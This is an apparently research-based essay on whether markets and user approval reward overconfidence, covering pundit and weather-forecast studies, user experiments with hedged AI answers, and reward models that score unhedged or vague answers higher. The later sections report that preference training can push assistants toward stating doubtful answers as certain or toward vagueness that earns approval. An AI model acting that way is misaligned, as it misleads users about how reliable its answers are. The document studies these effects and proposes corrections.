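Two advisers share 100 customers, and each is wrong on 30% of questions. The overclaimer states every answer as certain and starts with 60 customers, because confidence makes a good first impression. The honest adviser flags doubtful answers and starts with 40. A customer who notices one of the overclaimer's errors leaves and never buys from anyone again. The honest adviser keeps all 40, because customers forgive errors that came with a warning.

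If customers notice a share d of errors, the overclaimer loses a fraction 0.3d of the remaining customers at each sale. After n sales, 60 × (1 − 0.3d)ⁿ customers remain.

| Share of errors noticed | Overclaimer's customers after one sale | After ten sales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 52 |
| 10% | 58 | 44 |
| 25% | 56 | 28 |
| 50% | 51 | 12 |
| 100% | 42 | 2 |

After one sale, the overclaimer is ahead of the honest adviser's 40 even if customers notice every error. After ten sales, the overclaimer leads only if customers notice fewer than about 13% of errors, since 0.6 × (1 − 0.3d)¹⁰ equals 0.4 when d is about 0.13. Someone who uses an AI assistant every day reaches ten consultations in ten days, so repeat business can favor the honest adviser even when most errors go unnoticed.

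This result depends mostly on the assumption that customers forgive the honest adviser's errors more readily than the overclaimer's. If customers were equally likely to leave either adviser over a noticed error, both businesses would shrink at the same rate and the overclaimer would always stay ahead. If they were half as likely to leave the honest adviser, the break-even point would rise from 13% to about 25%. The experiments on witnesses support some forgiveness for people who admitted they were unsure. But Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even with full feedback, which is a reason not to assume too much forgiveness.

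The break-even point also depends on where departing customers go and how many new ones arrive. If those who leave the overclaimer move to the honest adviser, the break-even point after ten sales falls to about 6%, and the overclaimer's lead after a single sale is no longer guaranteed. If 100 newcomers arrive before each sale and divide 60 to 40 like the original customers, the break-even point rises to about 25%, because the overclaimer can keep replacing disappointed customers with people who haven't yet been disappointed. Overclaiming therefore does better in a fast-growing market than in one with a settled clientele.

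The starting split depends on who the customers are. If most were like the reflective thinkers in the study by Palmeira and Heath, the overclaimer might not start with a lead.

Finally, the example assumes that people notice a fixed share of errors, but people in Sah and colleagues' experiment checked a confident adviser less often than an unsure one. They checked the confident adviser about 13% of the time, which happens to be almost exactly the break-even point.

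### Political experts and fame

Audiences have rarely noticed political commentators' errors, because until recently nobody kept systematic records. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years keeping them. He collected some 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to a newspaper column quoted by Marquette University Law School. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that for each question, experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. Tetlock could then compare the ratings with what happened.

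The experts claimed to know much more than they did. Philip Tetlock says in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events to which experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. Those who forecast dramatic change did far worse. In ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005, which Tetlock describes in *The problem with punditry*, "boomsters" gave rosy scenarios an average probability of 65%, but 15% came true. "Doomsters" gave bleak scenarios an average of 70%, and 12% came true.

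The more famous forecasters in the study did worse. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) describes fame as the one consistent difference between good and bad forecasters, and quotes Tetlock's explanation: a "symbiotic triangle" of experts who sound authoritative, media that want ratings, and an attentive public. Tetlock asks readers to imagine choosing a guest for a television programme. One expert confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia. The other describes forces for and against stability and thinks things will probably stay as they are. Most producers would book the first, although the second is more often right about such questions.

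The correlations behind this story are more modest than press accounts suggest. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that experts who habitually argued "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident, with a correlation of 0.37, and received less media attention, with a correlation of 0.28. The habit therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in media attention (0.28 squared), so the media must have covered many humble experts and overlooked many overconfident ones.

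The correlations also don't show that fame makes experts exaggerate. Tetlock writes that causality surely runs in both directions, since overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek attention more eagerly. A third possibility is that devotion to one big idea makes people both overconfident and entertaining. Tetlock calls such people hedgehogs, after a Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. In his account, hedgehogs make more mistakes than foxes but get more media attention.

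The experts gave these forecasts to a researcher, with no audience to impress, so their overconfidence may well have been sincere. If so, the media only had to keep inviting people who were already too sure, and didn't need to persuade anyone to exaggerate. Competition can fill a market with overconfident advisers by selecting them, even if no adviser ever changes what he says.

### Followers of sports pundits

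Tetlock's evidence doesn't show whether audiences want confident pundits or editors merely think they do. Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten tried to find out by studying Twitter, where people choose whom to follow. They began with the television host Jim Cramer, who told viewers in 2008 that the bank Bear Stearns was fine, about a week before it collapsed. But a stock tip has no end date, so a pundit can always say that viewers didn't wait long enough, whereas a prediction about a baseball game can be checked against a definite result.

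For *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) gathered more than a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They counted a prediction that one team would "destroy" another as confident, and one that it would "beat" the other as not confident. They classed people who claimed sports expertise as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts and as amateurs if it had not. They estimated how the number of followers varied with confidence and accuracy, controlling for the age of the account, how often its owner tweeted and how much the owner engaged with others.

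Among professional pundits, consistent confidence was associated with almost 17% more followers, while predicting every game correctly was associated with only 3.5% more. For amateurs, the figures were almost 20% and 7%. Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the public itself, because amateurs have no network or newspaper to please. According to Science 2.0, professionals were right 47% of the time and amateurs 45%, both worse than a coin toss, but professionals scored 0.480 for confidence and amateurs 0.313.

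These figures come from a regression on observed accounts, so they cannot show that a pundit would gain 17% more followers by adopting stronger language. Most followers had probably arrived before the playoffs, perhaps for a pundit's jokes, inside news or past career as a player. Lively people may be more likely both to attract followers and to write "destroy". The word is also an odd measure of confidence, since it can refer to a big win as well as a certain one.

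The comparison with accuracy is weaker still. ESPN's account made 27 of the predictions, and former football coach Lou Holtz's made nine. Someone guessing at random on 27 games will often get as few as 40% or as many as 60% right. A few dozen games therefore reveal very little about a pundit's skill, and followers who ignored such a record may still have cared about accuracy. The study's advantage over laboratory markets is that it observes a large number of people making free choices in their ordinary lives. But they were choosing whom to read for pleasure, without the risk of losing a bonus or a patient over a bad tip.

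### Commercial and official rain forecasts

Rain forecasts look like a better test, because people use them to make decisions and find out the next day whether it rained. Companies compete to supply them, while a government service also issues them but doesn't need to win customers. If competition causes overconfidence, the companies' forecasts should be more overconfident than the government's.

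Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts the American broadcaster The Weather Channel issued for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. Forecasts of 40% to 90% for the next few days were well calibrated, but low ones were not. When the company forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

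Bickel and Kim point to the company's software as the cause, rather than to pressure from customers, who complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella for nothing. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of editing the percentages directly. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying weather figures that would fit the new words. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent. The company was also less certain of dry weather than it should have been, which is the opposite of overconfidence. When it forecast a 20% chance of rain, 94.5% of days were dry, compared with the 80% that the forecast implied.

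The company's long-range forecasts were overconfident. Nine days ahead, it often announced either no chance of rain or a 60% chance. Across all the probabilities it announced that far ahead, the actual frequency of rain ranged only from 12% to 32%. Staff rarely adjusted forecasts more than six days ahead, so these numbers came almost directly from a computer system. A forecaster who gave the average frequency of rain every day would have done better.

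*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. It compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service, the official American forecaster, by how much each reduced the squared-error penalty relative to always stating the average frequency of rain. For next-day forecasts from October to March, the National Weather Service cut the penalty by 46.9% and The Weather Channel by 42.0%. From April to September, the figures were 35.8% and 33.0%. Their forecasts covered slightly different hours in the western states, but the National Weather Service also did better in the north-east, where the hours matched.

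But the official forecasts were poorly calibrated too. Most of the probabilities the service used were off by more than chance could explain, and on average it understated the likelihood of rain. Its three-day forecasts for the warmer months averaged 15.8%, while rain fell 21.9% of the time. So an organisation with no customers to win can still be miscalibrated for other reasons. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), an earlier study, compared about a year of official and media forecasts for Oklahoma City and found no clear best forecaster.

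Commercial forecasting also produced finer probabilities than the official service offered. CustomWeather, which supplies energy, travel and media businesses, gave probabilities to the nearest percentage point, while the other two forecasters used steps of ten. These finer distinctions were informative for forecasts up to six days ahead, as Bickel and colleagues found that rain was usually more likely when the company's figure was one point higher. Its forecasts beyond six days were poor, and its founder told them that the company had to derive those percentages from low-resolution data.

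The Weather Channel let its guess about how users would react override its best estimate of the weather. It deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed that users would take an even chance as an admission of ignorance. It rained on only about 22% of the days in the sample, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. Bickel and colleagues conclude that the policy made the forecasts worse. Neither study tested whether users would have misread the number.

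## How people respond when an AI assistant sounds sure or unsure

The Weather Channel had to guess how people would react to a 50% forecast. Researchers who study AI assistants can test people's reactions by giving them the same answers with and without signs of doubt. Their experiments measure whether people rely on an answer, whether they end up more accurate, and whether they like the assistant or would use it again. Only liking and willingness to return measure demand. A user can rely heavily on an assistant that misleads her, or be annoyed by one whose doubts saved her from a mistake. When people rely less on a hedged answer, that may be the hedge's intended effect.

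### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured all three outcomes. The researchers gave 404 online participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing generated these answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only plain answers. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

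| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Desire to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system, as the demand explanation predicts. Impersonal hedges didn't make people less willing to use it, but their effects on agreement and accuracy were too small to be statistically reliable. A company could therefore use impersonal hedges without losing users, though they might protect users from the system's errors less than first-person hedges do.

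Participants' comments suggest why the wording mattered. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People draw much the same distinction with human advisers.

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Hedges still helped because the system made so many mistakes. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. At those rates, random hedging improves accuracy only if the assistant is wrong on more than about 26% of questions, or about 43% with the impersonal wording. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis,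 but they suggest that an assistant that is right nine times in ten would slightly reduce users' accuracy by hedging at random.

Because the hedges were placed at random, they carried no information about which answers were wrong. Participants who disliked the first-person hedges might have felt differently about a system that hedged mainly when it was wrong.

### Other things that make an answer sound sure

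In a study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 301 participants judged how likely a language model's answers to sets of 40 questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, were to be right. According to their university, UC Irvine (2025), participants consistently overestimated the model's accuracy when it used its default wording. The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, using "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

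Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. An assistant can therefore sound surer just by writing more. *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of people answering questions with AI partners, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the effect of its confidence varied substantially with the quality of its explanation.

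A bare statement may be the most persuasive way to give an answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones such as "It's definitely…". Pressure to please users could therefore make assistants sound more certain just by removing "I think", without adding words like "definitely".

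Rathi and colleagues also tested whether hedges work equally well in different languages. They showed bilingual participants hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it often in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. But the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent, because Japanese speakers hedge routinely and a hedge is therefore a weaker warning. When told to express its confidence, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but listeners discounted the hedges enough to cancel out the benefit. If an assistant hedged constantly in English, users might learn to ignore its hedges too.

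People's trust in an answer and willingness to share it are closer measures of demand than their reliance on it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured both in an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants saw answers that Google's AI had given to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One version highlighted passages in orange where the AI had low confidence, and another also highlighted high-confidence passages in green. Highlighting made people less willing to trust or share the answers, whether it showed high or low confidence.

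That result fits better with a preference for answers that give no indication of confidence than with a simple preference for confident ones. If people simply preferred confident answers, green highlighting should have helped. But several of the queries concerned political disputes, where readers may distrust any claim to certainty. Li and Aral also found that links to references raised trust just as much when the references were broken or invented. A company that wants its assistant to look reliable therefore has easier ways to do so than overstating the assistant's confidence.

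### When hedges fall on the wrong answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. In their puzzle task, a human helper describes a piece and an AI worker picks it out from 24 similar ones. A description such as "the pink piece" may fit several. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves and asked whether, as the helper, they would accept each move or step in. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

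When people saw the AI's original messages but not its board, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. The description gave people something to check without making the AI sound less confident.

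The researchers then added hedges to the descriptions. Because they knew the correct pieces, they could hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, but this change was not statistically reliable. Overall, people who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

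A commercial assistant has no answer key, so another version placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty. The researchers had asked the model to divide its belief among the available pieces, and they added a hedge when that belief was widely spread. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves. Random placement would have given about 64%, the share of all moves that were wrong.

| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted when the model's uncertainty placed the hedges |
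|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged by mistake | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The fall from 87% to 49% comes from only 13 wrongly hedged moves, and Poelitz and colleagues report it without a separate statistical test. The other changes in the table could also be chance. But together they suggest that misplaced hedges lead people to reject good work, and that an unhedged mistake may look safer when other moves are hedged.

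If rejecting a right move is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the model's hedges had no net benefit. Of every 100 hedges, 69 fell on wrong moves, where they lowered acceptance by 16 percentage points and prevented about 11 mistakes. The other 31 fell on right moves, where they lowered acceptance by 38 points and led people to reject about 12 good moves. For the benefit to equal the harm at these rates, about 70% of hedges would have to fall on wrong moves.

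That standard gets harder to meet as assistants improve. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and hedges on five of its ten errors and nine of its 90 right answers. Although it is five times as likely to hedge when it is wrong, nine of its 14 hedges are on right answers. Users may reasonably come to see its caution as a nuisance. Some of the apparent dislike of honest uncertainty could be dislike of hedging in the wrong places, which better calibration would fix.

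The position paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) responds to the objection that users prefer decisive answers by arguing that an assistant can flag a single date or line of code without slowing the user down. But in an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people more likely to agree with the AI, and more confident when they did. That might make hedging more acceptable, but it would help users only if the answers they accepted were right.

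### When the assistant declines to answer

Abstention tests users' patience more, because it gives them nothing they can use. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 Americans to rate an AI's responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct and some were invented. In four of the five groups, the AI abstained on two or four questions, either without explanation ("I'm unable to answer that question") or with a reason, such as conflicting information.

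People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least with abstentions. They rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they did not simply mistake them for facts. On a five-point scale, they rated definite answers about 1.9 points above abstentions, but correct answers only about 0.75 points above invented ones. Abstentions without a reason scored about 1.2, near the bottom of the scale. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 when there were two abstentions, but made no reliable difference when there were four.

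After the last question, participants rated the assistant as a whole on 13 items, including trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. These ratings did not differ reliably among the five groups. The exception was people with a strong dislike of ambiguity, who rated the assistant that always answered 0.41 points higher on average than the assistants that sometimes abstained. So the study contains evidence for and against demand for confident answers, depending on whether people rate single answers or the whole assistant. A company that collects ratings of single answers would learn to avoid abstention, while one that asks about the whole product might see little reason to.

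The experiment's design put abstention at a disadvantage. Participants who saw no abstentions got nine correct and nine invented answers, and those who saw two abstentions got eight of each. The abstentions had therefore replaced one correct answer and one invented one, so the more cautious assistant was still wrong on half the questions it answered. Nahar and colleagues found that people didn't rate its remaining answers as more accurate, and wondered whether users fail to see caution as a sign of discernment, but the abstentions in this experiment showed no discernment. A well-calibrated assistant would mostly withhold its wrong answers, and participants had no chance to reward one that did. They were also rating answers to questions they hadn't asked, so an invented answer could satisfy them without any consequences for them.

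### When a wrong answer is always available

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) looked instead at whether users abstain. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also see advice from an AI model. To make this advice wrong, the researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. After the first experiment, they used recordings of its wrong answers.

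| Experiment | Questions people declined to answer, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: nothing at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: nothing at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, nothing at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

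When people had access to the AI, they almost stopped saying "I don't know". When nothing was at stake, they got 9.2% of questions right with the AI and 27.5% without it, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The second experiment asked about confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. Someone whose usual assistant is mostly right has good reason to expect help with a film question. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the six questions correctly, although all those tested failed on the hardest one. The experiments can't show whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily, or be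 worse off for it, if the advice were usually right.

These experiments are also weak evidence about demand, because nobody could choose a rival assistant that admitted ignorance and the researchers didn't vary how sure the AI sounded. When advice was free and nothing was at stake, people in the second experiment requested it on 5.4 of the six questions, which suggests they strongly wanted answers. When they stood to gain ten cents for a right answer and lose ten cents for a wrong one, requests fell to 4.9. In the third experiment, the same stakes reduced requests from 5.3 to 4.5. People seem to want unreliable answers a little less when they have something to lose.

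Feedback matters for AI advice, as it did for human advisers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and the researchers found the two equally persuasive. In the break-even calculation from the first section, users without feedback notice almost none of the errors, so an overconfident assistant would lose hardly any of them.

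One of these experiments compared AI and human advisers directly. Participants followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human ones 65%, and a good record helped the AI more. But Li and Aral found that people trusted identical information less when it was labelled as AI output than when it was labelled as an ordinary search result.

### Repeat use and willingness to pay

There is very little direct evidence on whether people would return to a calibrated assistant or pay for one. Studies by Kim and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues asked participants about future use at the end of a single session, when their answers committed them to nothing. Neither study followed people for weeks to see whether an assistant's honest statements of uncertainty made them more or less likely to keep using it.

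Trust seems to matter for sales. In a survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more had higher odds of being willing to pay something for an AI service. For a monthly payment, the odds were about 1.5 times as high for each step up in trust. But among those willing to pay, trust did not reliably predict how much they would pay. These are correlations, and they may arise because people who already find AI useful both trust it and are willing to pay for it. The survey also doesn't show whether calibration would raise trust, by preventing bad surprises, or lower it, as the highlighting did in Li and Aral's experiment.

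Researchers already have the tools for a better test. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of assistants tailored to individual users, participants talked to four AI models and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers picked one model at random, and anyone who had bid at least what it cost to provide could buy access at that cost. Because the bid didn't affect the price, people did best by bidding the most they would pay, just as forecasters do best under Brier's score by stating their real beliefs. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a similar procedure to measure what people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it succeed or fail.

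Both studies used real money, but neither was designed to compare calibrated and overconfident assistants. An experiment could do so by offering customers two versions of one assistant, with the same answers but different stated confidence, and taking bids for each before and after several weeks of use. The first bids would measure how much new customers value stated confidence, and the later bids would measure how much they still value it after seeing the assistant's mistakes.

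## How user approval enters the training of assistants

Experiments in which people bid for an assistant are rare, but developers have long asked people to choose between pairs of answers. A reward model learns from these choices, and its scores guide the assistant's training. People's preferences therefore affect training more directly than they could through sales figures.

### From choices to scores

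The reward model takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. Developers usually assume that the gap between two scores determines how often people pick each answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time when it is one point ahead and 88% when it is two points ahead. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. By the same formula, if A beats B with probability P, A's score should be ln(P/(1 − P)) points higher than B's.

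The assistant then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developer also limits how far the assistant can drift from its starting point (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. Ordinary users' ratings can also feed into training, as thumbs-up clicks did for a version of GPT-4o.

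The reward model is trained on which answer the rater chose, but not on why. If a rater picks an answer for its clear explanation, and that answer also contains no "probably", the model may learn to score unhedged answers somewhat higher.

### What assertive wording can earn

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that raters compare answers that differ only in wording, and pick the flat version over the hedged one 60% of the time. Flat wording then gains ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points. Suppose also that a flat statement loses 80% of the time when the rater notices that it is false, which lowers its score by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points. For simplicity, the example assumes that the two effects add up and that raters completely forgive a hedged error.

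If the answer has a probability p of being right, and raters notice a share n of errors, flat wording changes the expected score by

0.41 − (1 − p) × n × 1.39.

This is the break-even calculation from the first section, with reward points in place of extra business. When raters notice every error, flat wording earns more reward than hedging only if the answer is more than about 71% likely to be right, so training rewards hedging on doubtful answers. When raters notice 30% of errors, the threshold falls to about 3%, so training rewards stating almost anything as fact, including answers with a 90% chance of being wrong.

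The result also depends on how much raters forgive hedged errors. If they penalize a hedged error half as much as a flat one, the 71% threshold falls to about 42%. If they penalize both equally, flat wording always scores better, even when raters catch every mistake.

The final training step can turn raters' mild preference into a fixed habit. Developers commonly train the assistant to maximise its average score minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the starting model. The solution multiplies the starting odds of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Suppose raters choose flat wording 60% of the time and the assistant starts out using it half the time. If β is 1, the assistant ends up using flat wording 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds of flat wording rise by a factor of about 58, and the assistant uses it 98% of the time.

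Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training amplifies agreement with a user's beliefs. To a first approximation, training makes an assistant more agreeable if agreeing answers earn higher average scores than other answers. In their computational experiments, higher scores for agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. The same reasoning should apply to overconfidence, provided that reward models do give higher scores to answers that sound sure.

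### From raters' choices to reward models

In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public collections of preferred and rejected texts for expressions of certainty and doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters seem to have had a small bias against doubt but no preference for added certainty. But the texts differed in many other ways, and some of the hedged ones may have been worse for other reasons.

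A reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant trained on these collections penalised hedges much more heavily. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, paired with openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies that people would pick the plain version more than 99% of the time, far more often than the raters did.

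The assistants of the time changed in the same direction. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the raw model and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while a version trained on preferences used more emphatic phrases. These models are long out of date, and the versions may have differed in other ways.

Raters who see one pair of answers at a time also have no way to mark an assistant down for the lasting damage its confident mistakes do to users' decisions. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game, deciding in each whether to rely on an AI helper's answer, with feedback after every round. For one group, the helper sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. It was well calibrated after that, but players still made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds. The figure was 98% for another group, whose helper had instead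 sounded doubtful about five right answers.

Reward models also respond to confidence stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took nearly 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers from a benchmark and added random confidence ratings out of ten. When a reward model called ArmoRM scored two copies of each worse answer that differed only in the rating, it gave the copy with high confidence the higher score 87% of the time. ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in 92% of pairs without ratings, but in only 41% when the better answer had a low rating and the worse one a high rating.

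The strength of the bias varied. A model trained by direct preference optimisation scored the confident copy of a worse answer higher only 59% of the time. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence ratings, so raters are unlikely to have taught this bias directly. The reward models may instead have learned a broader association between doubt and poor answers.

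Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. It added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of right and wrong answers to four sets of questions. The paper argues that a competent reward model should rank answers in the same order as OpenAI's ranking in the first section, from unhedged right answers at the top to unhedged wrong ones at the bottom.

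The table's second column gives the share of cases in which a wrong answer scored higher when hedged than when stated flatly. The third shows how much hedging a right answer reduced its chance of outscoring a wrong one, and the last gives this reduction after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat flat one, by question set | Cost of hedging a right answer (points) | After correction |
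|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 27–39% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The models usually scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without hedging, except for AllenAI's model on one set of questions. The benchmark leader, listed last in the table, did especially badly on school maths, where it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

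OpenAssistant's model, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, showed the mildest bias. It is the oldest of the five and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so its preferences may be weak in general. On these complete answers, it scored the unhedged wrong version higher 61% to 73% of the time, so the gap Zhou and colleagues measured with sentence openings probably overstates its bias against hedges.

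### From reward models to assistants

A biased reward model doesn't necessarily make an assistant less calibrated, because the same training can also make it more accurate. Leng and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested each on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. After ordinary preference training, calibration error rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13, although they conclude that the training worsened calibration.

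When Llama reasoned step by step about school maths, preference training raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its calibration error from 44% to 26%. Its stated confidence was apparently close to 100% both before and after. The reward model may have helped keep confidence that high, but it can't have caused overconfidence that was already there. That may have come from the example answers used in the previous stage of training.

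### Biases that people do not share

Reward models can also favour answers that people dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions in each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They then compared the choices of four reward models with those of people.

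The reward models gave the vaguer answer a higher score about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from those of most human judges on more than half of the pairs. They also picked the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for reward models.

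The vagueness result should be read with some caution because most of the questions concerned research on language technology, and the three human judges were among the paper's authors. Other users might mind vagueness less. The judges for the other four features were paid participants.

Training for approval could make an assistant vague instead of overconfident. "Exercise supports health" is almost certainly true, so an assistant can state it without hedging and remain well calibrated, but the claim is not very informative. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove false. In the invented example, a vague claim stated without hedging would gain the 0.41 points for sounding sure, with little risk of losing 1.39 for a noticed error.

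These results also weaken the link between overconfidence and demand. If a reward model penalises hedges more than raters do, some of the resulting overconfidence arises because the developer measured people's preferences poorly. That part should also be easier to fix, since correcting a bias that people don't share need not reduce their approval of the assistant. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test hedges. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues points to the same kind of exaggeration, but it used different texts for the raters and the reward model.

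### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues devised two corrections, neither of which needs new human judgements. One retrains the reward model on preference pairs in which each answer appears with both a high and a low confidence rating. The model is trained to score preferred answers higher with the high rating and rejected answers higher with the low one. Retraining reduced how often their model scored a rejected answer higher with the high rating from 94% to 38%, and the model was still about as good at picking the better of two ordinary answers.

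The other correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how the developer uses it. A program removes the stated confidence, obtains a score for the bare answer and compares that score with a running average of recent ones. It then calculates

adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5).

An answer that scores one point below average loses another 0.8 points if the assistant said it was 90% sure, but gains 0.6 if it said 20%.

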